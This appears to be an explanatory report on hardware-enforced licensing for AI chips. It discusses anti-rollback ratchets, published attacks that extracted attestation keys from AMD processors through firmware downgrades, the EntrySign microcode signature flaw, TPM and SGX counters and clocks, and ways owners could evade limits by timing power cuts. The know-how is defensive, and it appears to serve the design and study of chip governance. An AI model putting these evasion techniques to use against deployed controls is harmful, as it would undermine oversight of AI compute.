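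In March, NVIDIA gave developers and Windows testers a beta driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter. Two German technology sites found that the card mined at full speed with this driver. NVIDIA said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported that other websites had copies by then.

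Withdrawing the driver could not undo the mistake, because it had a genuine signature and no expiry date. Smith expected that Windows users could keep mining with it indefinitely. The damage was limited because large mining operations preferred Linux and other checks in the driver still worked, including one on the card's connection to the computer. But miners had a strong incentive to get around the restrictions. Smith estimated that an unrestricted card would make a profit of about $5 a day, which would cover its $329 list price in 66 days.

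A version ratchet would not have blocked this beta driver on its release, because it came from a new development branch and was newer than the drivers with the full limiter. To block it later, NVIDIA would have had to release a corrected driver with a higher number and then make every card reject any lower version. A card whose owner never installed the corrected driver would have kept accepting the beta.

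Smith noted that every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had included the limiter, so miners had no unrestricted release to return to until NVIDIA created one. AI chips already in use lack this protection because all their releases so far are unrestricted.

A manufacturer of licensed chips would also need to control its own test firmware. Engineers may need versions that run without a license, and a leaked copy with a normal signature would work on every customer's chip. The manufacturer could sign these versions with a separate key that only its test chips accept, or tie each copy to one chip's device ID.

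### A key that outlasted the firmware update

Old firmware can also defeat attestation on AMD's server processors. Their Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) feature encrypts the memory of a cloud customer's virtual machine so that the cloud company cannot read it. Before sending any secrets, the customer asks for signed proof that the server has this protection. The customer is in a similar position to a regulator, since both rely on a report from a chip held by someone they don't trust.

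In the original design, a separate security processor inside the main chip signed the proof with a key derived from a secret in the fuses. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, examined this design on Naples, the first generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. They found a flaw in how the security processor's firmware checked signatures. AMD had already released a repaired version, but Naples had no ratchet to block older firmware, so it still accepted the flawed version. The researchers loaded that version and used it to extract the signing keys of three processors.

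Reinstalling the repaired firmware did not help, because the key stayed the same for the life of the processor. Anyone who had the key could sign a report that named any firmware version, or claim that a computer without SEV was a protected AMD server. A thief who could order a virtual machine on another server to move could also use the key to pose as a genuine destination. Even a fully updated server would then send its contents in a form that the thief could decrypt.

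AMD told the researchers that it could revoke the key that signed the old firmware by changing a fuse setting. The researchers examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done this. Even if it had, revocation would have been too late for any processor whose attestation key someone had already extracted.

The same weakness would be serious in a licensing scheme. An owner could return a chip to old firmware, extract its attestation key and use it to sign false reports to the regulator that the chip had installed the license check and raised its ratchet. The chip could keep running without having done either.

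### Keys derived from the firmware version

Buhren and colleagues proposed that the attestation key should depend on the firmware. If S is the secret in the fuses, V₁ and V₂ are the versions of two layers of firmware, and KDF is a function that derives one key from other values, then

- A = KDF(V₁, S)
- B = KDF(V₂, A)
- attestation key = KDF(B)

Only the processor's boot ROM would read S, and it would block further access before starting any other program. Each layer of firmware would receive just the value meant for it. Flawed firmware could then expose the key for its own version, but not the key for the repaired one. The customer would ask AMD for the certificate that matches the repaired version, and a report signed with the old key would fail verification against it.

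AMD adopted a similar idea with Milan, its third generation of EPYC. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that it uses a chain of hashes. The root secret corresponds to version 255, the highest possible, and each hash gives the value for the version below:

T₂₅₅ = root secret, and Tₙ₋₁ = H(Tₙ)

Version 5 firmware receives a key based on T₅. It can calculate T₄ by hashing T₅ once, but it cannot calculate T₆, because nobody can feasibly reverse the hash. The real design repeats this for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode. AMD then issues a certificate that, according to the IETF wiki, covers one physical processor together with one set of firmware.

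These keys do a different job from a ratchet.

| If the owner loads old firmware | Version ratchet | Key derived from the version |
|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | No | Yes |
| Can it pass as new firmware in a report? | It cannot produce one | No |
| Does someone have to check a report? | No | Yes |
| Fuses burned for each new minimum version | At least one | None |

A cloud customer only needs to detect old firmware, because the customer can then refuse to send any data. An AI regulator can only refuse to send licenses, which does not stop an owner whose firmware runs without one. Licensing therefore requires a ratchet that prevents old firmware from running. Version-derived keys would make the chip's report about its ratchet trustworthy, even if someone had broken an earlier release.

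### Fuses that anyone could still burn

Milan has no ratchet for its bootloader, so AMD relied on the derived keys alone. To test whether those keys were enough, Shen and Qin loaded old firmware affected by a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. Milan's boot ROM checked the signature on the encrypted firmware but never checked the decrypted program. A valid signature did not guarantee that the program was AMD's, and the researchers ran their own code on the security processor.

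The version-derived keys initially limited the damage. AMD had raised the bootloader's version number when it addressed the flaw in 2021, so the researchers' code received only the keys for the lowest version and could not sign as if it were updated firmware.

Shen and Qin then found that AMD had protected the secret fuses against reading but not against writing, so old firmware could burn more bits in the areas that held the root secret and other security settings. They found two independent ways to use this to recover the full root secret with software alone. With that secret, they could forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD had not released. Researchers had previously extracted the same secret by disturbing the processor's power supply, but a software attack is much easier to carry out across a whole data center.

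Shen and Qin recommend a hardware lock that blocks further writes to these fuses. The processor had an error-checking system that could have detected altered bits in the secret, but AMD had left it off. Shen and Qin suggest turning it on and removing a little-known feature that lets a chip trust a different firmware signing key.

AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action because the attack depended on a flaw that was already public. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) likewise calls the loader flaw a "legacy attack" that is impossible on firmware from 2021 onward. Newer firmware helps owners keep intruders out of their own servers, but an owner who wants to carry out the attack can choose to load older firmware. AMD cannot remove the flaw from the boot ROM of processors it has already sold, though its later Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs check the decrypted program.

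The missing write protection matters particularly in Petrie's design, where firmware must burn fuses in the customer's data center. That firmware should be able to write to only the license counter and the ratchet. Nobody can turn a burned bit in write-once memory back into a 0, but someone may still be able to burn the remaining bits. For example, a device ID of 0101 could become 0111. Storing the ID beside its inverse, 1010, would expose the change, because the inverse would have to become 1000, which requires turning a 1 back into a 0.

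Mistakes in a boot ROM are best found before manufacture. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues reviewed Caliptra, an open design for a security component that chipmakers can build into data center processors, in *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023). They found that a malicious part of the surrounding chip could make the ROM verify a clean firmware file and then load a different one. Caliptra's developers had fixed this and every other reported flaw by mid-October 2023, about two months after the review began.

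The review also warned that an electrical disturbance can change a value while firmware reads it from fuses. If a chip misread its ratchet as 3 when the fuses held 5, it would accept firmware version 4. Kisliakov and colleagues recommend reading such values several times at random intervals, although they consider voltage sensors and other hardware defenses more effective.

### Forged microcode signatures

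In 2025, Google researchers disclosed EntrySign, a weakness in how AMD processors check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. AMD signs its microcode updates, and the processor is supposed to reject any that AMD hasn't signed.

A digital signature covers a hash of the data, so the check is safe only if nobody can find two different files with the same hash. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that AMD used CMAC, a message authentication code, instead of a proper hash. Anyone who knows the CMAC key can construct a second file with the same CMAC output as the genuine one, and AMD's signature is then valid for both.

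Every processor needed the CMAC key to check an update, so extracting it from one would compromise every other processor that shared it. The researchers recognized the key from an old Zen 1 processor as an example key printed in a public US standard. AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4. With it, they could forge both microcode updates and the public key that the processor used to verify them. This is close to Rohlf's scenario of a single flaw in every chip.

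AMD replaced the weak function with a secure hash. It also updated the security processor's firmware so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load any microcode. The protection depends on that newer firmware, and a participant on the same mailing list soon asked whether a downgrade would bypass it. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, replied in January 2025 that he was not sure yet.

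AMD again relies on detection for confidential virtual machines. It says a customer can check the attestation report to confirm that a server has the repair. This works for customers who can take their data elsewhere. If a licensed AI chip had a similar flaw, the manufacturer would need to repair it and then raise a ratchet on every chip. Otherwise, owners could return to the weak check and load forged firmware.

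The repair also took a long time to reach owners. Google reported the flaw on September 25, 2024, and AMD sent a fix to its customers on December 17. Google and AMD announced the flaw on February 3, 2025, but AMD's update for its newest server processors was not due until April. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) notes that an operating system update cannot fully solve the problem because the complete fix has to come from the computer's manufacturer. A license check for AI chips could face similar delays if server makers had to test and distribute it.

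### Enrolling chips already sold

For new chips, the manufacturer can install the license check and raise the ratchet in the factory. Updating chips already in customers' data centers requires the cooperation of their owners, who have little reason to give it because, after the update, a chip that could run indefinitely needs permission to keep running. Petrie would therefore have regulators verify the update by attestation and, where they cannot compel it, make it a condition of future purchases or the warranty.

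A cautious enrollment would have five steps:

1. The owner installs the firmware with the license check, in every copy that the chip keeps.
2. The chip runs the new firmware long enough to show that it works.
3. The chip raises its ratchet above the last version without the check.
4. The regulator sends a nonce, and the chip signs a report containing the nonce, its device ID, its firmware version and the ratchet's value.
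5. The regulator compares the report with the manufacturer's records and marks the chip as enrolled.

The report has to come after step 3, when the owner can no longer go back to the old firmware. Other attestation reports can become outdated, but a ratchet's value never falls. A chip whose ratchet stood at 5 last year is still at 5 or higher today, so the regulator needs another report only if the manufacturer finds a flaw and requires a higher minimum.

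The report is only as trustworthy as the key that signed it. The H100's private key is fixed, so an owner who extracted it through any old firmware could forge an enrollment report. A regulator could have more confidence if the chip signed with a key derived from the new firmware's version, but a chip already sold can do this only if its hardware can keep the underlying secret from old firmware. Otherwise, before the regulator relied on the fixed key, the manufacturer would need to search its earlier releases for flaws that could expose it.

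Attestation also cannot account for a chip that sends no report. Suppose the manufacturer's records show that a company bought 10,000 chips, but only 9,700 enroll. The other 300 might be broken, in storage, resold or still running without a license. The regulator could ask to see them, or count them against the company's next order. It would also have to follow up on spare boards, which may sit in a warehouse with old firmware for years before someone installs them.

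The conditions Petrie suggests put pressure on companies that expect to buy more chips. A large cloud provider that replaces its chips every few years would risk far more by hiding 300 old ones than it could gain from them.

Even willing owners have a reason to hesitate, because raising the ratchet prevents them from returning to the old firmware if the new version is slower or unstable. The manufacturer could enroll a small share of each cluster first and wait a few weeks before continuing. Most chips could then run without a license for a little longer, but a faulty update would affect fewer of them. If an update permanently disabled thousands of chips, owners would probably stop cooperating.

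## Counters and clocks that survive a power cut: TPM and Intel SGX

Fuses can record license numbers and firmware versions, but a usage meter or a clock changes too often for them to record. A clock also has to account for the hours when the chip has no power. Designers of ordinary computers faced the same problems years before anyone proposed licenses for AI chips. They built many of their solutions into the TPM, which is found in many personal computers, and Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX is a processor feature that runs a program in a protected area of memory called an enclave, which the computer's operating system cannot read or change.

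### Certificates that work a limited number of times

In *Offline Count-Limited Certificates* (2008), Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues at MIT consider a certificate from Alice that Bob may use only once. As with license 7, Bob can use it with Dave, restore an old copy of his hard disk and use it again with Ed. If Dave, Ed and Alice cannot contact one another, Ed cannot know about the first use.

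The MIT solution puts one small trusted device in Bob's computer, with a monotonic counter and a private signing key. The device can sign the counter's current value together with some data, or it can raise the counter by one and sign the new value together with some data. Ed does not have to trust anything else in Bob's computer, including its operating system and processor. The scheme has four steps:

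1. Alice sends a nonce, and Bob's device signs it together with the counter's current value, say 40. Alice writes that value, the device's public key and the permitted number of uses into the certificate, and signs it.
2. When Bob wants to use the certificate, Ed gives him another nonce. Bob's device raises its counter and signs a record containing the new value, the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
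3. Bob shows Ed the certificate and every record that his device has signed since 40.
4. Ed checks the signatures, makes sure that no counter value is missing, and counts the records that name this certificate.

Ed might see these records:

| Counter value | What Bob's device signed |
|---|---|
| 41 | Use of another certificate |
| 42 | Use of Alice's certificate with Dave |
| 43 | Use of another certificate |
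| 44 | Use of Alice's certificate with Ed |

If the certificate allows one use, Ed rejects it because of record 42, but if it allows three, he accepts it. Bob cannot leave out record 42 without creating a gap, or relabel it without breaking the signature. Restoring his hard disk does not lower the counter, so the device will never sign another record numbered 42.

The drawback is that Bob has to keep and show every record, including those for other certificates. The exchange takes longer as the log grows, and Ed learns about Bob's other dealings. Sarmenta and colleagues suggest that Bob occasionally send his log to a trusted party, which would sign a summary so that he only had to show newer records. They tested the scheme on two laptops with the TPMs of the time. Each signed counter operation took about a second, and the TPMs added three to four seconds to each transaction. That delay is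 too long for a subway turnstile but would hardly matter for a weekly license.

An AI chip that uses one series of licenses doesn't need a log, because it only has to remember the number of the last license. A log would help if one protected counter had to serve several issuers or several kinds of license. The chip could keep the records in ordinary flash and check the whole log each time it starts, and the regulator could sign a summary at each renewal. If a record was missing, the chip would have to stop until the issuer helped, so the owner would need good backups.

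The scheme can also move a certificate from one computer to another. Bob's device signs a record that transfers the certificate to Dave, and Bob's log then shows that he no longer has it. Intel could have used a record like this to let customers move On Demand licenses without leaving a usable copy on the first processor. But the first chip has to sign the transfer, so an owner could not recover a license from a chip that has failed.

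### Counters in Intel SGX

An SGX enclave saves data between runs by encrypting it and handing it to the operating system, which stores it on an ordinary disk. After a restart, the processor has no record of which copy is the latest. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker who restores old data to keep spending a bank balance that has already run out.

Intel offered a separate counter service to prevent this. *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*, by Intel engineers Cen and Zhang, describes how the service kept its counters in a database arranged as a tree of hashes. Each pair of counters had a hash, each pair of hashes had another, and so on up to a single root, so changing any counter or restoring an old value would change the root. A security engine outside the main processor held the current root in replay-protected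 storage, so it could protect many counters by storing one short value. An AI chip could protect a meter, a log and several license numbers in the same way.

Matetic and colleagues found the service slow. Raising a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the computer, and reading one took 60 to 140. The memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. The table shows how long it would last at different write rates.

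| How often the counter rises | Time until the memory wears out |
|---|---|
| Every 250 milliseconds | 3 days |
| Every second | 12 days |
| Every minute | 2 years |
| Every hour | 120 years |

A license number that rises once a week would never come near this limit, but a meter that saved its reading every second would wear out the memory in less than two weeks.

Matetic and colleagues found that reinstalling Intel's software or removing the motherboard battery deleted all the counters. Each counter had a unique ID, so a program could at least detect that its own was gone. A license check that detected this would have to stop, as it would after detecting restored flash memory.

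Intel later withdrew the service from most computers that would matter for AI. According to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, a support page last reviewed in August 2021, the company removed the service from Linux with version 2.9 of its SGX development kit but kept it on Windows 10. According to another Intel support page, server hardware lacks the enclave that provides the service. A license check running in SGX on an AI server would therefore have no counter of its own. Intel points developers to the TPM for counters and to remote servers for the time.

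*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) describes monotonic counters as unavailable for SGX and warns of a related attack, cloning, in which an attacker runs two copies of the same enclave at once. Developers usually plan for rollback, but many overlook cloning. Suppose two copies of a license program both read the counter at 6, and both accept license 7 before either raises the counter. To prevent this, the program should first raise the counter, in a single operation that returns the new value, and accept license 7 only if that value is 7. The second copy would get 8 and refuse the license.

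### Machines that keep one another's counters

ROTE avoids slow and fragile counters by keeping its counters in the memory of other machines. Before an enclave saves new data, it raises its counter and sends the signed value to a group of helper machines, each with its own SGX processor. The helpers record the value and reply. The enclave saves its data once a second round of messages confirms that enough helpers have the value. When the enclave restarts, it requests its latest counter value from the group and compares it with the number in the saved data.

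Some helpers may be switched off, and an attacker may have broken into others. If u is the number that may be unreachable and f the number that may lie, the group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

helpers. With one of each, n is 4, and the enclave waits for three replies. Any later group of three must include at least two of the helpers that recorded the latest value. One of those two may lie, but the other will report the true number.

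An update took one or two milliseconds on a local network and hundreds of milliseconds when the group was spread over long distances. The helpers' memory did not wear out. Matetic and colleagues conclude that an attacker can defeat the system only by returning every participating machine to its initial state.

That guarantee is strong for a bank whose machines are in several places, but much weaker for an AI cluster, because one owner controls all the chips and could reset them together. The issuer could require its own signature before chips form a new group, or it could run one of the helpers itself. Either way, the cluster would need to contact the issuer after a complete shutdown, as would a chip that relies on nonces. With a group, the owner would still avoid that contact when only a few chips restart.

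Researchers still study such groups because newer products have the same gap. Ponnapalli (2025) notes that current systems for protecting whole virtual machines do not stop an attacker from restoring an old disk, and presents Rollbaccine, software that copies disk writes to backups. Chockler and Gotsman developed a general model of groups in which some machines fail and others lose recent data to a rollback.

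### Saving a fast counter only occasionally

A TPM can count quickly without wearing out its memory. The *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the standard from the industry body Trusted Computing Group (TCG), defines a counter with two copies. The working copy is in fast memory that loses its contents without power. The TPM updates the permanent copy only at an orderly shutdown or when the count reaches a multiple of a fixed step.

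Suppose the step is 1,000 and the power fails when the count is 7,412. The permanent copy still holds 7,000, and resuming from there would repeat numbers the TPM had already used. The TPM therefore sets the count to 7,999, the highest value it could have reached without another save, so the count may skip some numbers but never goes backward.

TCG chose 7,999 over 8,000 so that repeated power failures wouldn't make the counter skip more and more values. The next increase brings the count to 8,000 and triggers a save. If the power fails again before that increase, the TPM reads 7,000 from permanent memory and returns to 7,999. Starting from 8,000 would force the TPM to skip another thousand after each failure, even if nobody had used the counter in between. The step in real TPMs is a power of two, and the standard's example uses 4,096.

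The standard also requires that, if an owner deletes a counter and creates another with the same name, the new counter start above any value that a counter with that name has ever held. A TPM can ensure this by storing the highest value among its deleted counters.

Rounding up suits a prepaid usage meter well. A power cut erases Petrie's meter, and the owner can lose nearly all of a 6.8-day license. If the meter saved its reading after each hour of work, the owner would lose at most an hour. This would take about 163 saves per license, or about 26,000 over three years of continuous work, a small fraction of the writes that wore out the SGX counters.

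The step between saves must suit the unit being counted, however. The largest step in the TPM standard is 2^32. A counter of clock cycles would advance that far every 2.5 seconds, so it would need 37 million saves in three years. An AI chip would have to use a larger step or count in larger units, such as seconds of work.

### The TPM's Clock

The TPM also has a timer called Clock. tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock*, the manual page for a program that reads it, defines Clock as the number of milliseconds for which the TPM has had power since someone last cleared it. Clock therefore stops whenever the computer is off. The TPM reports three other values with it:

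- The reset count rises when the TPM starts afresh, for example after a power cut.
- The restart count covers events since the last reset, including orderly shutdowns.
- The "safe" flag shows whether the TPM can be sure that it has never reported a higher Clock value.

The flag is needed because the TPM saves Clock only from time to time. After a sudden power cut, Clock resumes from the last saved reading and can repeat readings it gave before the cut. Android's copy of the TPM reference code sets the flag to "no" whenever the last shutdown was not orderly. Once Clock passes its next save point, it must be higher than any earlier reading, so the flag can change back.

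The developer Niedermayr (2026) reports that the standard lets a TPM wait at most 2^22 milliseconds, or 69.9 minutes, between saves of its clock reading. One firmware TPM instead saved its reading about every four seconds while in use, and developers worried about the wear on its memory. Over three years of constant use, it would write up to 23 million times, compared with about 22,600 times at the longest interval.

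An owner can move Clock forward but not back. The reference code that TCG (2014) published rejects any new value below the current one. Moving Clock forward would only make a license expire sooner, so an owner has no reason to do it, but an intruder could do it to end every license on a machine. The issuer would then have to provide new licenses that expire at later Clock readings.

In Android's copy of the TPM code, Clock does not advance while permanent memory is unavailable, and any function that relies on Clock fails. An owner who blocked writes to that memory would freeze Clock but could not use it. A licensed AI chip should likewise stop if it cannot save its clock.

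### Holding back a seven-day license

Suppose an AI chip has a clock like the TPM's and a license that expires after seven days of powered-on time. The chip saves the clock's reading every 70 minutes. The owner runs the chip for 69 minutes and then cuts the power. When the chip restarts, the clock resumes from the last saved reading, so those 69 minutes aren't counted. If the owner kept doing this, the license would never expire.

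If each of the constant restarts took ten minutes, the chip would lose about 13 percent of its working time. An owner whose only alternative was an idle chip would accept that loss.

The designer can prevent this by counting the sudden restarts. If C₀ is the clock's reading when the license begins, C its current reading and R the number of restarts after a sudden power cut, the chip calculates the time used as

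(C − C₀) + 70 minutes × R

In the example, C never rises above C₀. But the license still expires after 144 restarts, because seven days contain 144 periods of 70 minutes. By then the chip has worked for about 6.9 days. The chip must record each restart permanently before it begins work, or the owner could erase the restart along with the time.

Moving the clock forward at each start has the same effect and needs no separate count of restarts. After a sudden power cut, the chip sets its clock to the latest time it could have reached before the next save, as the TPM's fast counter does when it skips from 7,000 to 7,999. A third option is for the chip to refuse all work until the clock is "safe" again.

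| Defense | What the owner gains by cutting power before every save | Cost of one accidental power cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited work | None |
| Count restarts | Nothing | Up to 70 minutes of the license |
| Move the clock forward | Nothing | Up to 70 minutes of the license |
| Wait until the clock is safe | Nothing, and the chip is idle about half the time | Up to 70 minutes of waiting |

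An honest owner would probably prefer losing part of a license to leaving a whole cluster idle for an hour. Saving more often would reduce the loss in every case but cause more wear. The chip can also avoid the loss during an orderly shutdown by saving the exact reading.

Clearing a TPM resets its Clock to zero. This is reasonable when a computer gets a new owner, but on an AI chip it would let the owner extend a license as often as they liked. The chip should either have no such command or delete all its licenses when someone uses it.

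### Three sources of time

A clock that stops without power, like the TPM's, cannot enforce a calendar date. An owner can leave a chip with a seven-day license unpowered for two years and still get seven days of work from it. But the clock does limit stockpiling of licenses. If an issuer signs 20 licenses today that all expire seven powered-on days from now, the owner gets a total of seven days of work from them, rather than 140.

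A battery-backed clock keeps running while the chip is off. Intel's SGX service included one, which counted seconds from a reference point and did not give the calendar date. To enforce a seven-day license, a program could record the reading at the start and stop 604,800 seconds later.

If the clock's battery dies or the owner removes it, the clock may start again from an earlier reading. Intel dealt with this by attaching an epoch to each reading, a random value that changes whenever the clock resets. Cen and Zhang explain that a program should compare the epochs of its two readings and distrust the elapsed time if they differ. An AI chip that found a new epoch would have to stop until the issuer sent it the current time. The owner would gain nothing by removing the battery, but a battery that failed with age could shut down an honest owner's chip.

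An attacker may also leave the battery in place and slow the oscillator, the part whose regular vibrations drive the clock. If the clock ran 10 percent slow, a seven-day license would last 7.8 days. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a clock that corrects itself for changes in temperature and pressure. If its sensors detected something abnormal, the chip could delete the private keys it uses for licensing. However, a broken air conditioner could also cause abnormal readings, and deleting the keys would then be a drastic response.

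The chip can instead get the time from a trusted server by sending it a nonce, which the server signs together with the current date. The reply passes through equipment that the owner controls, so the owner can delay it but cannot change the date. If a reply dated Monday arrives on Thursday, a chip that sets its clock by it will be three days behind. Intel's advice for SGX on Linux has the same weakness because the request goes through untrusted software.

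To prevent this, the chip can time the exchange. If the reply takes three days to arrive, the chip adds three days to the signed date. If the chip's own oscillator is accurate, the result may be slightly ahead of the true time but never behind it.

Satellites could provide signed time without an internet connection. O'Gara and colleagues say the authenticated signals of Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, are harder to fake than GPS. But a broadcast cannot contain a separate nonce for each chip, so an owner could record the signal and play it back later. O'Gara and colleagues note that satellite methods may therefore need a secure clock near the chip.

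| Source of time | After a month without power | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clock that stops without power | A month behind | Owner can save a license by leaving the chip off |
| Battery-backed clock | Correct | Dead battery, altered oscillator |
| Signed time from outside | Unknown until a new message arrives | Delayed messages, unavailable server |

### Parts for an AI chip

O'Gara and colleagues draw on the same ideas in their list of components for AI chips. They present the components as research topics and do not offer a finished design for any of them.

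| What the chip must record | Proposed component | What a sudden power cut costs |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses used | One fuse for each license | Nothing once the fuse has burned |
| Work done | Fast memory, with a capacitor to power a last copy to flash | Nothing if the last copy succeeds |
| Work done, on a chip without a capacitor | Flash, with the count rounded up at each start | Some unused allowance |
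| Calendar time | Protected real-time clock | Nothing while its battery lasts |

They warn that an attacker may time a power cut so that the chip saves a wrong value. A chip with a capacitor has this weakness if the owner can block the last write.

Combining the capacitor with rounding up would close that gap. Before starting work, the chip would write a mark in permanent memory to show that the saved count was out of date. It would remove the mark only after successfully saving the final count. If it found the mark at the next start, it would round the count up. Honest owners would normally lose nothing, and an owner who disabled the capacitor would lose part of the license at every restart.

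O'Gara and colleagues doubt that rounding up would work for an exact count of events as frequent as arithmetic operations. The TPM's counter suggests that it could work for licensing, which does not need an exact count. A license for a week of work still serves its purpose if a power failure shortens it by an hour.

The meter also needs protection while the chip is running. O'Gara and colleagues want it to be outside the user's control and resettable only on permitted occasions, such as the start of a new license. Only one trusted component should have access to the permanent memory, because rounding up is useless if the owner can restore an earlier reading. If the chip uses standard flash, they suggest putting it in a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply to prevent electrical attacks.

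A clock or tamper sensor that must never stop needs its own power. O'Gara and colleagues propose a battery inside the enclosure that would last through restarts, shipping and storage. Larger batteries could sit outside, where technicians can replace them. If someone removed those, smaller batteries inside would allow enough time for normal maintenance before triggering the chip's defenses.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo proposing a secure processor that would enforce rules on AI chips, goes further and suggests a fail-safe that would destroy the chip if it lost all power. An attacker would then gain nothing by waiting for the batteries to run down. But spare chips forgotten in storage would also be destroyed when their batteries ran out, so owners would need to be very confident in the batteries.

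### Limits on work and limits by date

A usage meter is enough if the regulator wants to limit how much work a chip can do. Petrie's example license allows about 163 hours of work at 1.7 GHz. A smuggler who steals the chip gets only those 163 hours, whether they use them this week or in two years. The meter and the license number need protection from rollback, but the chip does not have to track the date.

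A chip needs a clock when its permission to run must end on a certain day. If several countries agreed to stop large training runs on January 1, chips with unused licenses could continue after that date. Capping the number of unused licenses would limit how long the chips could continue, but only an expiry date would invalidate all the licenses at once.

An expiry date also makes replay harmless if the license sets no limit on the amount of work. If such a license lets a chip run until January 1, the owner gains nothing by using it twice, so the chip would not need to record which licenses it had used. A license that also limits the amount of work needs both the clock and the records.

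A chip without a persistent clock can enforce an approximate expiry date if it contacts the issuer at each start. It sends a nonce and starts a seven-day countdown without waiting for the reply. Permission ends no more than seven days after the request, and delaying the reply only shortens the time the owner can use the chip. A power failure erases both the countdown and the permission. An ordinary timer is enough if the owner cannot slow it down.

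This arrangement avoids the battery and its possible failures, but the owner must contact the issuer at least once a week and after every restart. A battery-backed clock would therefore be most useful in data centers that restart often or keep their chips off the internet.

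## License checks built into thousands of places on a chip

A chip that discards its license whenever it loses power does not need a protected clock or counter. Petrie's 2025 proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works this way. It builds on the fallback in his earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, where a chip without spare secure memory sends a new nonce at every start. The 2025 design builds thousands of license checks, each needing its own license, into the circuits of a new chip, whereas the firmware design has only one check.

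Petrie considers two attackers. The main one is a secret project to unlock at least 10,000 chips, with a billion dollars and a lot of hardware expertise. The one that is harder to defend against is a government that openly attacks chips it holds and may have had people inside the companies that designed or made them.

### One security block

Petrie calls each check a security block. It contains a random number generator, a circuit that verifies signatures, a usage allowance, and some function that the rest of the chip needs. It works as follows:

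1. When the power comes on, the block sets its allowance to zero and generates a random 128-bit nonce.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the issuer.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a license for each nonce, and the owner returns the licenses to the chip.
4. Each block checks the signature and compares the nonce in the license with its own. If both are right, it raises its allowance by a set amount.
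5. The block lowers the allowance by one each time it performs its function, and stops performing it at zero.

The function each block controls can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Other blocks might control addition. If many of these functions stopped, the chip would produce wrong answers or none.

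The signature circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion.

### No record to restore

A security block saves no record of used licenses, so an owner can't restore an old one as in the example of license 7. The block keeps its nonce and allowance in circuits that lose their contents without power, and every start replaces the nonce and sets the allowance to zero. Restoring the board's flash memory changes neither. The block rejects an old license because it contains an old nonce. Installing older firmware doesn't bypass the check either, because the check is part of the circuit and the manufacturer builds the issuer's public key into the chip's permanent wiring.

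Users of the forum LessWrong discussed the same problem, and one worried that owners could keep resetting a chip's counters to reuse genuine licenses. In *All of jamesian's Comments + Replies*, jamesian guessed that AI chips would have some persistent memory that is hard to modify, but was unsure whether it would be on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Another participant was less worried about a memory that owners could only reset to zero, since the chip could treat a zero as suspicious. Petrie's block does not need to detect the reset, because an allowance of zero permits no work.

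Nobody can update fixed circuits, so if someone stole the issuer's private key, the manufacturer could not replace the matching public key on chips it had already sold. Petrie would therefore require several signers, as in his firmware design, and use different keys for different batches of chips. He also recommends keeping backups of the private keys in several places, because destroying the keys would be as serious as stealing them, since every chip would stop once its allowance ran out.

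A design error would be just as permanent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that security mechanisms on AI chips will probably have irreparable flaws unless governments and companies make a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### A license for every block

A 128-bit nonce takes 16 bytes, so a chip with 1,000 blocks sends 16 kB per renewal and one with 10,000 blocks sends 160 kB. Petrie estimates about 10 kB. The table shows the effect on the issuer and on a cluster of 10,000 chips.

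| | 1,000 blocks per chip | 10,000 blocks per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nonces from one chip | 16 kB | 160 kB |
| Nonces from the cluster | 160 MB | 1.6 GB |
| Signatures needed to restart the cluster | 10 million | 100 million |
| Signatures per second for a million chips, each renewed twice a day | 23,000 | 231,000 |

A connected data center could easily send this much data. Signing it would take more work, though the issuer could reduce that work with a tree of hashes like the one Intel used for its SGX counters. The issuer would sign only the root for each chip, and each of 10,000 blocks would receive that signature and the 14 hashes linking its nonce to the root. The blocks would need extra circuits to check those hashes.

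Petrie acknowledges that the outgoing nonces may also raise concerns about data theft at data centers that keep their chips off the internet. A guard who inspects the nonces cannot tell random numbers from encrypted secrets.

A restart leaves the chip idle until new licenses arrive, as with any chip that relies on nonces. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't immediately stop a running cluster. As a backup, he proposes satellite links or carrying the nonces and licenses on storage devices.

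The block holds no secret, so it cannot sign its requests, and the issuer cannot tell which chip produced a nonce. A licensed company could submit nonces from smuggled chips as if they came from its own. If the issuer granted only as many licenses as the company's registered chips needed, each license used on a smuggled chip would leave a registered chip without one. An attestation key like the H100's could prevent this substitution by signing the chip's list of nonces. Someone who extracted that key could disguise the source of a request but could not sign a license.

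### How random the nonces must be

A saved license would work again if any block with the same public key generated its nonce a second time. Petrie puts the chance of this at about 10^-25 for each new nonce, assuming 36 × 10^12 earlier licenses. However, the inputs in his footnote give only a tenth as many:

1,000 blocks × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licenses a day × 1,825 days = 3.65 × 10^12

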